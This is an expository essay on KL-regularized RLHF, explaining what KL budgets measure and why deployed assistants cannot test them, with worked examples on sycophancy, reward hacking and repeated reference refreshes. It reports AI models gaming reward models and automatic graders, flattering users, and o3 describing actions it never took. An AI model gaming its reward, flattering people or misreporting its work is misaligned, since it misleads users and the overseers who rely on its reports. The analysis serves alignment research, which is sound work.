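# Why production assistant pipelines are a poor test of KL-regularized RLHF

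## KL-regularized RLHF and what a claim about a KL budget says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on human judgments of its responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The second model makes errors, and strong optimization tends to find responses that score well only because of them. The usual safeguard is a penalty on how far the language model moves from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. RLHF with this penalty is called KL-regularized RLHF.

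Chat assistants such as ChatGPT came out of roughly this kind of training, and people cite them as evidence about the KL penalty. They might argue that a modest penalty is enough because assistants mostly behave well, or that it isn't because assistants flatter users and pad their answers. Both arguments depend on linking a finished product's behavior to a particular amount of KL divergence, which is harder than it seems.

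### The pipeline and its objective

Training begins with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text. Developers first train it on examples of good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then sample several responses to each prompt and ask people or another AI model to compare them. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns a number r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. In the standard Bradley–Terry version, the difference between two responses' rewards determines the predicted probability that one is preferred to the other, so a response that scores one point higher is predicted to win about 73 percent of comparisons.

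The model now in training is the policy, written π. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy, usually of the supervised fine-tuned model, serves as the reference model, written ρ. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the objective in its common form:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL divergence from the reference, multiplied by a coefficient β, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. Some papers use the opposite convention. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) multiplies the divergence by 1/β, so a larger β there weakens the penalty.

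Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, one short and one long. The reference model gives the short answer 90 percent of the time and the long one 10 percent. After training, the policy gives each half the time. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for the short answer and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for the long one. The average of these over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, 0.51 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). A policy that always gave the long answer would have a divergence of ln(10) = 2.30 nats, the maximum in this example.

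Real prompts have far too many possible responses to compute that sum. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes the practical substitute, which is to sample a response from the policy, score its tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) under both models, and add up the differences in log probability. The same total therefore means a smaller average difference per token in a longer response. Ten nats is about 0.4 nats per token over a 24-token continuation, but 0.02 over a 500-token answer.

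The penalty serves more than one purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models, used it to keep the policy's outputs varied and the policy itself within the range where the reward model was valid. In the paper's experiments on writing style, where the human labelers judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats limiting reward-model errors as the main purpose. The hope is that these errors are small enough near the reference policy for the reward model to guide the policy toward better outputs.

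If training could find the exact maximum of the objective, the result would have a simple form:

π_opt(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference". Any response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. Among the other responses, probability shifts toward those with higher reward, and the shift is stronger when β is smaller.

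In the two-answer example, if the reward model scores the long answer one point higher, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives that answer 23 percent of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.07 nats. With β = 0.1, it gives the long answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the divergence reaches nearly the full 2.30 nats. These results are the same whether or not the long answer is better.

### Three quantities that share one name

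"KL budget" can mean the coefficient β, a target a controller tries to hold during training, or the divergence the policy has reached when training stops. People switch between these meanings, and a claim that is true of one may be false of another.

The coefficient β sets the reward penalty per nat of KL divergence, so how far the policy moves from the reference depends on the scale of the rewards. In the example with β = 1, doubling the reward gap from one point to two while keeping β fixed raises the long answer's share from 23 to 45 percent and the divergence from 0.07 to 0.41 nats. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by normalizing their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's own samples. Without such a convention, a β of 0.05 in one project is hardly comparable to a β of 0.05 in another.

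Even a fixed scale does not settle the matter, because real training stops short of the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let β vary:

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

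If the policy's KL is 12 nats and the target is 10, the relative error e is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. At 40 nats, clipping limits the rise to the same 2 percent, so the correction is gradual however far the KL exceeds the target. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" sets targets of 6 nats for vivid description, 10 for positive sentiment, and 8 in a test with simulated labels. Its summarization runs use a constant β instead.

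Training can miss its KL target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a case in its ablation of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most common in early RLHF. The adaptive controller started with a KL coefficient of 0.05, but partway through training the policy had drifted so far from the reference model that the growing penalty outweighed the reward, and the reward began to fall. Someone who read only the configuration file would have thought the policy stayed close to the reference model.

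The divergence a run reaches is the quantity closest to what most people mean when they say a model "stayed close" to its reference. It can be measured even when training doesn't penalize it. Lambert shows a run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with β set to zero, in which the logged divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward keeps climbing. By Lambert's account, practice has moved from controllers to a small constant β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models. A developer can also limit the divergence by stopping training early. An outsider therefore can't tell how far a model moved from its reference by knowing whether β was zero or positive.

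### What counts as exploitation

The general term for this failure is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of the same course, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, while an overoptimized policy also does well on new examples if the reward model scores them, because the flaw is in the reward model.

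Length bias, which comes up often in arguments about assistants, is the tendency of a reward model, or of the people whose preferences it was trained on, to score longer responses higher regardless of quality. In an example from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained with a small language model as judge learned to produce implausibly long monologues full of tangents and repetition. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other exploits appeared. The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that wasn't used in training.

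Sycophancy is endorsing or flattering a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Shapira and colleagues measure it by how often a model agrees when a prompt conveys a false belief. Others use the word more broadly, to cover behavior such as excessive praise or emotional validation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about an update to its GPT-4o model, includes fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, groups sycophancy with verbosity because in both cases the reward model scores a correlate of helpfulness as if it were helpfulness itself.

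Neither long answers nor sycophancy in a finished assistant proves that the reward model was wrong. Some users want long answers, and Lambert points to a model, Starling Beta, whose extra length helped the people rating it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one. A reward model that reproduces the human preference fits its data accurately, so the error is in the data. Whether the policy is "exploiting" anything then depends on whether the standard is what raters chose or what would have served them.

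### Three claims about budgets

The threshold claim is that exploitation is negligible below some KL budget. Practitioners rely on such rules. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried initial KL coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run whose final divergence exceeded 20, because in its researchers' experience larger values went with repetitive, reward-hacking text. This is a sensible way to filter out broken runs, but it does not establish that runs below 20 were free of reward hacking. The cutoff also comes from one task, one response length and one set of rewards.

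The futility claim is that no useful KL budget prevents exploitation. The claim is limited to useful budgets because a policy that never leaves the reference exploits nothing but also learns nothing. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes close to a direct test. It trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and scored the results with a separate, larger judge. All the policies showed similar reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested KL penalties on coding tasks with an automatic grader. Without regularization, the model cheated the grader 49.8 percent of the time under the system prompt it had trained with. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but mostly by cancelling the training, since accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model.

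Both findings are about particular reward signals, and neither rules out a better tradeoff with a different one. Huang and colleagues make a more general theoretical argument that KL regularization is too weak to stop a policy from overfitting an inaccurate reward model.

The monotonic claim, that a tighter budget gives less exploitation, is the most modest. It doesn't require a safe threshold, and it can hold even if exploitation occurs at every KL distance. For very strong penalties, Shapira and colleagues derive something close to it: the change in sycophancy shrinks in proportion to 1/β, where β is the coefficient on the KL penalty. They also show that the pattern can break as the penalty weakens, because a few responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the effect.

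Few published arguments infer any of these claims from a deployed assistant, and the closest ones give no figure in nats. One reassuring argument, made in informal online debate, is that fine-tuning leaves a model near a pretrained baseline known to be fairly safe, so an assistant would have to move far from that baseline to try to threaten or bribe its raters. Kwa and colleagues, however, conclude from their proofs that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF with imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

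Among critics, Lambert (2025), in *The art of a good (reasoning) model*, comes closest to a claim about a KL budget. Users had reported that OpenAI's o3 described actions it could not have taken, and Lambert suspected the cause was too much reinforcement learning on long chains of tool use, which is "hard to regularize". Lambert presents this as a guess, and it concerns regularization in general. For sycophancy, the same talk blames preference data, in which agreement breaks ties between otherwise similar responses. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, adds that the GPT-4o episode was far from just a problem of training method. Another commentary, *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, concedes that outsiders can only reason backwards from results. Shapira and colleagues similarly say that the evidence on sycophancy after RLHF is mostly observational and often leaves open whether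 the reward, the optimization algorithm or the two together caused the increase.

### What a test would need

Evidence can support or refute a claim about a KL budget only if it links a known distance to a known outcome and rules out other explanations. To do this, it must meet five conditions.

1. A known reference. KL divergence relates two models, so a figure without the second model is meaningless. A policy might sit 5 nats from the model that began its last round of training and much farther from the one that began the first.

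2. A measured KL. A reported coefficient or target is no substitute, given how far runs with identical settings can diverge. The sweep from 0 to 0.1 above varied the coefficient; reading it as a result about budgets requires the distance that each run reached.

3. A fixed reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a KL penalty with an alternative technique and found that the penalty fell significantly behind when the reward model was weak. If the reward model improves while the budget changes, nobody can say which of them reduced the exploitation. This happens easily: in their online runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times after training had begun.

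4. Variation in the budget, with the data, the starting model and the algorithm held constant. A single assistant supplies a single point. Two successive versions supply two points that usually differ in a dozen other ways.

5. An outcome judged independently of the reward model, and preferably of the people whose choices trained it. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem with a KL penalty in place. Labelers preferred their summarizer's output to human-written reference summaries 96 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news articles. On inspection, the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copying kept the summaries accurate, which labelers had instructions to reward, but it was also quick to check, and the researchers suspected that labelers in a hurry had used it as a shortcut. The preference scores could not distinguish a good summarizer from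 one that had found the shortcut.

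## What theory says a KL budget determines about behavior

To predict an assistant's behavior from the KL coefficient β, we must first infer how far training moves the policy, then infer from that distance what the policy does. The exact optimum of KL-regularized RLHF has a closed form, so we can work out what extra information each inference needs.

### From coefficient to distance

Multiply every reward by a constant c and leave β alone. The objective becomes

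E[c · r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL)

The factor c in front doesn't change which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

The scale of a reward learned from preference data depends on how consistently raters choose, because a Bradley–Terry reward gap is the log-odds that they prefer one response to the other. A response that wins 95 percent of comparisons has a reward 2.9 points higher than its alternative. If a developer hires more consistent raters or discards close comparisons, the gaps grow and the same β allows the policy to move further from the reference model.

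Training code often rescales the reward again. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways of doing this. PPO implementations typically subtract the KL penalty from the raw reward and then normalize the result, which keeps the two in proportion. GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, but leaves the KL penalty out of this step. The effective β, in units of the raw reward, is then β times that standard deviation, so the penalty is weakest on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least. With a nominal β of 0.05, a prompt whose sampled rewards have a standard deviation of 2 gets an effective β of 0.1, while a prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets 0.005.

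The estimate of the KL divergence matters too. Let δ be the reference's probability for a sampled response divided by the policy's. Three estimators are in common use:

k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½ (ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

A programmer can subtract one of these estimators from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number attached to the response, or add it to the loss, the function that training differentiates directly. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward pushes the policy in the right direction on average, and that k2 in the loss gives the same push when the responses come from the current policy. Putting k1 in the loss fails because the reference model drops out of the derivative and what remains averages to zero. When Liu and colleagues trained a small math model this way with β = 0.5, its progress was nearly indistinguishable from a run with no KL penalty.

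GRPO puts the k3 estimator of KL divergence in the loss. This produces a pull back toward the reference proportional to 1 − δ, when the correct pull is −ln δ. Here δ is a response's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the trained one. As training makes a response more likely, GRPO's pull levels off while the correct pull keeps growing. For a response made ten times as likely, the pull is 0.90 instead of 2.30, and for one made a thousand times as likely, it is 0.999 instead of 6.91.

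*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the k1 and k3 KL estimators, each in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β between 0.05 and 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but collapsed partly or completely at every β tested with k3 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy on college science questions, which were outside its training data, was about 19 percent higher (relative) with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. These runs used an automatic answer checker as the reward, so they are evidence about how β affects training, but not about how much exploitation it permits.

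How far the policy ends up from the reference also depends on when training stops. A run with a tiny β that a developer halts early can finish closer to the reference than a run with a large β that converges.

### From distance to behavior

Suppose the distance is known. Shapira and colleagues work out what KL-regularized training does to any measurable feature of a response, and apply the result to agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Written with β as the weight on the penalty, their central theorem is

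change in agreement rate = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the reference model's own responses. This follows from the closed form: agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses carry above-average weight. For a yes-or-no feature the formula reduces to

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the reference's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Only m₁ − m₀ can be negative, so it alone sets the direction.

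If a reference model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time and the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 extra point, then at β = 1, m₁ is e, m₀ is 1, and the formula gives a rise in agreement of 20 percentage points. The table also includes a weaker penalty and a reward model with the opposite preference. Its last column assumes that only 5 percent of prompts carry a false belief and that the policy matches the reference on all the others.

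| Extra reward for agreeing | β | Agreement rate after training | KL on false-belief prompts (nats) | KL averaged over all prompts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| +1 | 1/3 | 83% | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 8% | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 1/3 | 1% | 0.17 | 0.009 |

The reward determines whether agreement rises or falls, and the budget affects how far. The KL distance alone doesn't determine the direction, since 0.11 nats is enough to move agreement from 20 percent up to 40 percent or down to 4 percent.

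When the penalty is strong, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so sycophancy rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The change in agreement is roughly p(1 − p) times the gap between those averages, divided by β. At β = 10, agreement in the example rises by 1.6 points. The KL divergence shrinks with the square of β, while the change in agreement shrinks only with β, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halves the rise in sycophancy.

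A similar square-root bound applies to the reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if rewards under the reference have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of the product of the KL divergence and the reward's variance. A policy can gain less than this at the same KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an exact result for the optimal policy, whose gain equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the first row of the table, the divergence is 0.109 nats from policy to reference and 0.095 from reference to policy, so with β = 1 the average reward gain is 0.20 points. The usual KL figure alone therefore doesn't determine even the proxy reward, let alone true quality.

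### Why more optimization can reverse the effect

The difference in mean reward can mispredict whether sycophancy rises or falls under stronger optimization, because exp(r/β) increasingly favors the highest rewards as β shrinks. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses score 0 except for a rare few with a very high score. Suppose 5 percent of the corrections score 3 and the reference again agrees 20 percent of the time. Agreeing responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.15, so weak optimization increases sycophancy. At β = 1, agreement rises to 26 percent, with a KL divergence of 0.66 nats. At β = 1/3, the high-scoring corrections dominate and agreement falls to about 1 percent at 3.1 nats, so the policy with the tighter KL budget is more sycophantic.

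Swapping the roles gives a more worrying case. If corrections all score 1 and a few rare agreeing responses score 3, agreement first falls from 20 to 15 percent at β = 1, then climbs to 83 percent at β = 1/3. A developer who tested only the β = 1 policy would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy. In general, each further increase in optimization changes agreement according to its covariance with reward under the current policy, whose distribution of responses has shifted from the reference's.

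The same analysis covers best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. The change in agreement is n times the covariance between agreement and Uⁿ⁻¹, where U is the response's rank by reward, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The strength of optimization depends on n rather than β. Only the order of the responses matters, so rescaling the reward has no effect. In the 20 percent example, best-of-4 agrees whenever at least one of the four samples does, which happens 59 percent of the time whether agreement earns one extra point of reward or a hundredth of a point.

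### Where the reward gap comes from, and how often it appears

A reward model learns which group to favor from comparisons between agreeing and correcting responses. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the mean gap has the same sign as the average log-odds of preferring agreement across these pairs. This average can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose agreement wins 60 percent of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1 percent of the time in the remaining tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so light optimization would reduce sycophancy.

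One experiment tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions, mainly from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA benchmarks, with added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer while admitting doubt. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The model generated 128 responses to each prompt, 64 with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

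The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar across the reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Part of the gap may reflect style, since a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or assertively, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Still, the reward models scored the correction higher on most prompts, so a single reward model can increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others.

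Their second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3 model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on those where it favored correction. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point. This is good evidence that the reward sets the direction, but weaker evidence about distance in reinforcement learning, because they varied n and included only one PPO-trained model.

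The theory also points to a remedy that leaves β unchanged. Subtracting the right penalty from the reward of agreeing responses keeps agreement at the reference policy's rate. Among all policies that avoid an increase, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the 20 percent example, the right penalty is 1 point at any β, which cancels the bonus. This remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested this minimal version in training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) also changes the reward. Its method adds a bonus that hedges against errors in the reward model, has no explicit KL penalty, and uses KL only to measure drift. In the paper's benchmark, the method reached a higher peak score than PPO on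 a held-out reward model, 1.43 against 1.20.

### What a known distance rules out

A KL divergence limits how common any behavior can become. The divergence over full responses is at least as large as the divergence over whether a response agrees, because differences in wording can only add to it. If the reference agrees 20 percent of the time and the policy is 0.11 nats away on those prompts, agreement can't exceed about 40 percent under any reward model. Agreement may also stay at exactly 20 percent, if the whole divergence comes from changes in tone or formatting.

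At the KL distances typical of RLHF, the budget only loosely limits how common a rare behavior can become. A response type that the reference model produces once in a million samples could rise to about 76 percent of samples within 10 nats, the highest KL target Ziegler and colleagues set in their style experiments. Within 1 nat, it could still reach about 10 percent.

A small KL budget can allow a large increase in the probability of a rare response, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, that response adds only about 0.09 nats to the total. Huang and colleagues argue that the average ratio without the logarithm is a better measure of risk, because it tracks how poorly the preference data cover the policy's responses. The same response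 adds 100 to that average. Their alternative to KL regularization penalizes such increases much more heavily.

The ceiling also depends on which prompts enter the average. Huang and colleagues average the KL term over a distribution of prompts, while *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) defines the budget as a limit that applies to each prompt. Averaging can nearly hide large changes on a few prompts. In the 20 percent example, a policy that agreed with every false belief would have a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the reference on those prompts. If they make up 5 percent of the total, the average is 0.08 nats, roughly a hundredth of Ziegler and colleagues' targets. Someone measuring KL on a mix of coding and translation requests could miss the change.

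Even a KL ceiling that holds on every prompt only limits divergence from the reference model, which may not be what anyone trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that imitates trustworthy people. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it is unsure. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person. Staying close to the imitator therefore doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it learned from.

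Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator in a situation it has never encountered. Such an imitator can't rule out simple behaviors, and maximizing a reward is often simple to describe. They prove that a policy can get nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on how briefly the reward and the new situation can be described. More training data barely helps, since simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Real language models only approximate this ideal. They also fine-tuned a policy against Mixtral-8x7B and found that it exploited the base model's failure to rule out simple behavior, a result they call bad but not catastrophic.

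### Rare responses with extreme scores

Whether a small KL budget limits the proxy reward at all depends on how extreme the rewards can get. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, which can be heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed if it falls at least as fast as some exponential.

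With heavy tails, no KL budget above zero caps the average proxy reward. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above some high score t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln((c/t)/P(t)), where P(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. Suppose P(t) = 1/t³, a heavy tail, and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy scores above t 1 percent of the time, and the KL is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 samples, and the KL is 0.0003 nats, while the reward still rises by at least about 10 points. If P(t) instead falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the KL stays close to 10 nats in both cases.

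Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy earns an enormous proxy reward but no more true utility than the reference. The small budget still limits how often bad responses occur, and at 0.0003 nats almost every response is unchanged. But it doesn't guarantee that a rise in proxy reward is a real improvement, and it limits average harm only if rare responses can't be extremely harmful.

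If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. Loosening the KL budget then eventually helps, and a tight budget mostly gives up potential improvement.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a light-tailed example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes large errors on mediocre responses but none on very good or very bad ones. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then picks out mediocre responses with large positive errors, and average utility falls back to its starting value.

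To find out which case applies in practice, the paper examined two reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

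Sampling rarely reaches extreme rewards, so the paper also reports a search for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The best sequence found was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while gaining less than 0.03 in average reward. A policy could gain far more at the same divergence by favoring ordinary high-scoring responses. This is reassuring about one way to exploit the reward in two fairly small models. However, the result covers only the sequences the search reached, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that its errors are light-tailed.

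Even with heavy tails, the theorem proves only that such policies exist. Whether training finds them depends on the algorithm and the starting model. However, Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when a controller holds KL near a fixed target, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs. A policy trained this way can raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, which need not increase KL.

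### Which budget claims are well defined

The value of β alone doesn't specify how far a policy can move from its reference, because rescaling the reward changes β's effect. Saying that a policy is 5 nats from its reference requires a stated prompt distribution but no reward model. If the KL limit holds on every prompt, the prompt distribution is unnecessary too, and the limit and the reference's rate of a behavior together give an upper bound on the policy's rate of that behavior under any reward. This bound is the only general safety guarantee a KL budget provides, and it is strong only when the budget is small or the behavior is extremely rare under the reference.

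A KL budget alone does not establish any of the three claims about exploitation. No positive threshold keeps worthless gains in proxy reward small for every reward model, because heavy-tailed errors can make those gains large at any positive budget. The futility claim is also false in general, since a reward that favors correction lowers sycophancy at every budget in the 20 percent example. The monotonic claim is false in general because of the case in which agreement drops from 26 percent at 0.66 nats to 1 percent at 3.1 nats. Each claim may be true of a particular reward model, reference and set of prompts, but testing it requires specifying those.

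## How refreshed reference models and model merging change the distance traveled

A KL budget only limits how far a policy moves from a particular reference model, and developers who train in several rounds often change the reference. Many use the policy from one round as the reference for the next, and some average the weights of several trained models. In both cases, every divergence in the training logs can stay small while the model moves far from the first round's reference, which had no preference training.

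### Three rounds at the same β

Suppose each round starts from the last round's policy, takes it as the new reference, and reaches the exact optimum. Each round then multiplies in another factor of exp(r/β). After k rounds on the same reward, the policy π_k and the original reference π₀ satisfy

π_k(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β) / Z_k(x)

This is also the optimum of a single round from π₀ with coefficient β/k. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove it for training on answers that a program can check, but the algebra is the same for a learned reward. If the rewards or coefficients differ between rounds, the exponents add:

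π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + … + r_k/β_k)

Three rounds with three reward models at the same β are therefore equivalent to one round with the average of those models at β/3. An error that all three reward models share enters the exponent three times, while errors that point in different directions partly cancel.

We can return to the example in which the reference model agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, agreeing earns one extra point of reward, and β = 1.

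| Round | Agreement rate | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.93 |

The per-round divergences add up to 0.32 nats before rounding, about a third of the true total. One round at β = 1/3 reaches the same endpoint.

A stronger penalty only slows this down. At β = 10, thirty rounds lead to the same 83 percent and the same 0.93 nats. Because each refresh resets the logged divergence to zero, a chart of it would never rise above about 0.0013 nats.

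### Why the divergences do not add

Each round's divergence averages a log ratio over the responses of the policy at the end of that round. The total averages the same log ratios over the final policy's responses:

KL(π₃ ‖ π₀) = E over π₃ of [ln(π₁/π₀) + ln(π₂/π₁) + ln(π₃/π₂)]

In the example, the first round's log ratio averages 0.11 nats over π₁'s responses but 0.54 over π₃'s, because π₃ agrees far more often and the first round made agreeing responses more likely. The second round's average rises from 0.12 to 0.31 for the same reason, and the third's stays at 0.08. The three averages over π₃'s responses sum to 0.93 nats.

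For two rounds, the closed form gives the discrepancy exactly:

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + (E_π₂[r₁] − E_π₁[r₁])/β₁

The last term is the amount by which the second round raises the first round's reward, divided by the first round's β. In the example it is 0.24 nats. If the second round changes only formatting, and formatting is unrelated to agreement, the term is zero and the two rounds' divergences add up to the total. If the second reward model takes a point off for agreeing, the policy returns to the original reference and the total divergence is zero. The logged divergences would then be 0.11 and 0.10 nats, close to the 0.11 and 0.12 logged for two rounds in the same direction, which end 0.47 nats from the original reference.

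For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance. A policy that takes k equal steps in the same direction ends up with about k² times the divergence of one step, but the divergences logged for each step add up to only k times that of one step. For three rounds at 0.11 nats each, this rule gives 0.98 nats, close to the true 0.93. The rule breaks down as the behavior approaches its limit. In the example, that limit is a policy that always agrees, which has a divergence of 1.61 nats.

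### Equal optima, different runs

Running k rounds at β has the same optimum as running one round at β/k, but real runs can still differ, partly because refreshing the policy changes which responses are sampled during training. Suppose one response in a thousand scores 3 points above all the others, and β = 1. A batch of 200 samples from the original reference has an 18 percent chance of including it. If the developer draws 100 samples, completes an exact round, and draws another 100 from the new policy, the chance is 88 percent, since the new policy produces the response about 2 percent of the time. This calculation is idealized, because a real round can hardly reinforce a response that it never sampled. Shu and colleagues prove that refreshing has this advantage whenever the high-scoring responses have some probability at the start. Their theorem is about finding correct answers, but the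 arithmetic is the same for a rare response that the reward model overrates.

Refreshing also makes β harder to compare across runs. In the summarization experiments of *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the coefficients tried for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference, and from 0.2 to 0.4 when the reference was reset during training. The larger values look like a much tighter leash. But one of the paper's comparisons ran for 1,500 steps, and the usual interval between resets was 200, which makes seven full intervals. Seven exact rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as one round at about 0.04, well inside the range for a fixed reference. (In practice a lower β did not reproduce the results of resetting.)

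### What people call iterated RLHF

Readers can't tell from the name "iterated RLHF" whether the reference model changed during training. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) defines the term as a loop that alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, with a KL constraint to a supervised fine-tuned model that the loop doesn't update. Others use the name for procedures in which the reference changes every round.

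A developer might restart from the original model each time a new reward model is ready, and also use the original model as the reference. Only the preference data then accumulates across rounds. In the 20 percent example, each round ends at 40 percent regardless of how many came before it, and the logged divergence is the total divergence from the original model.

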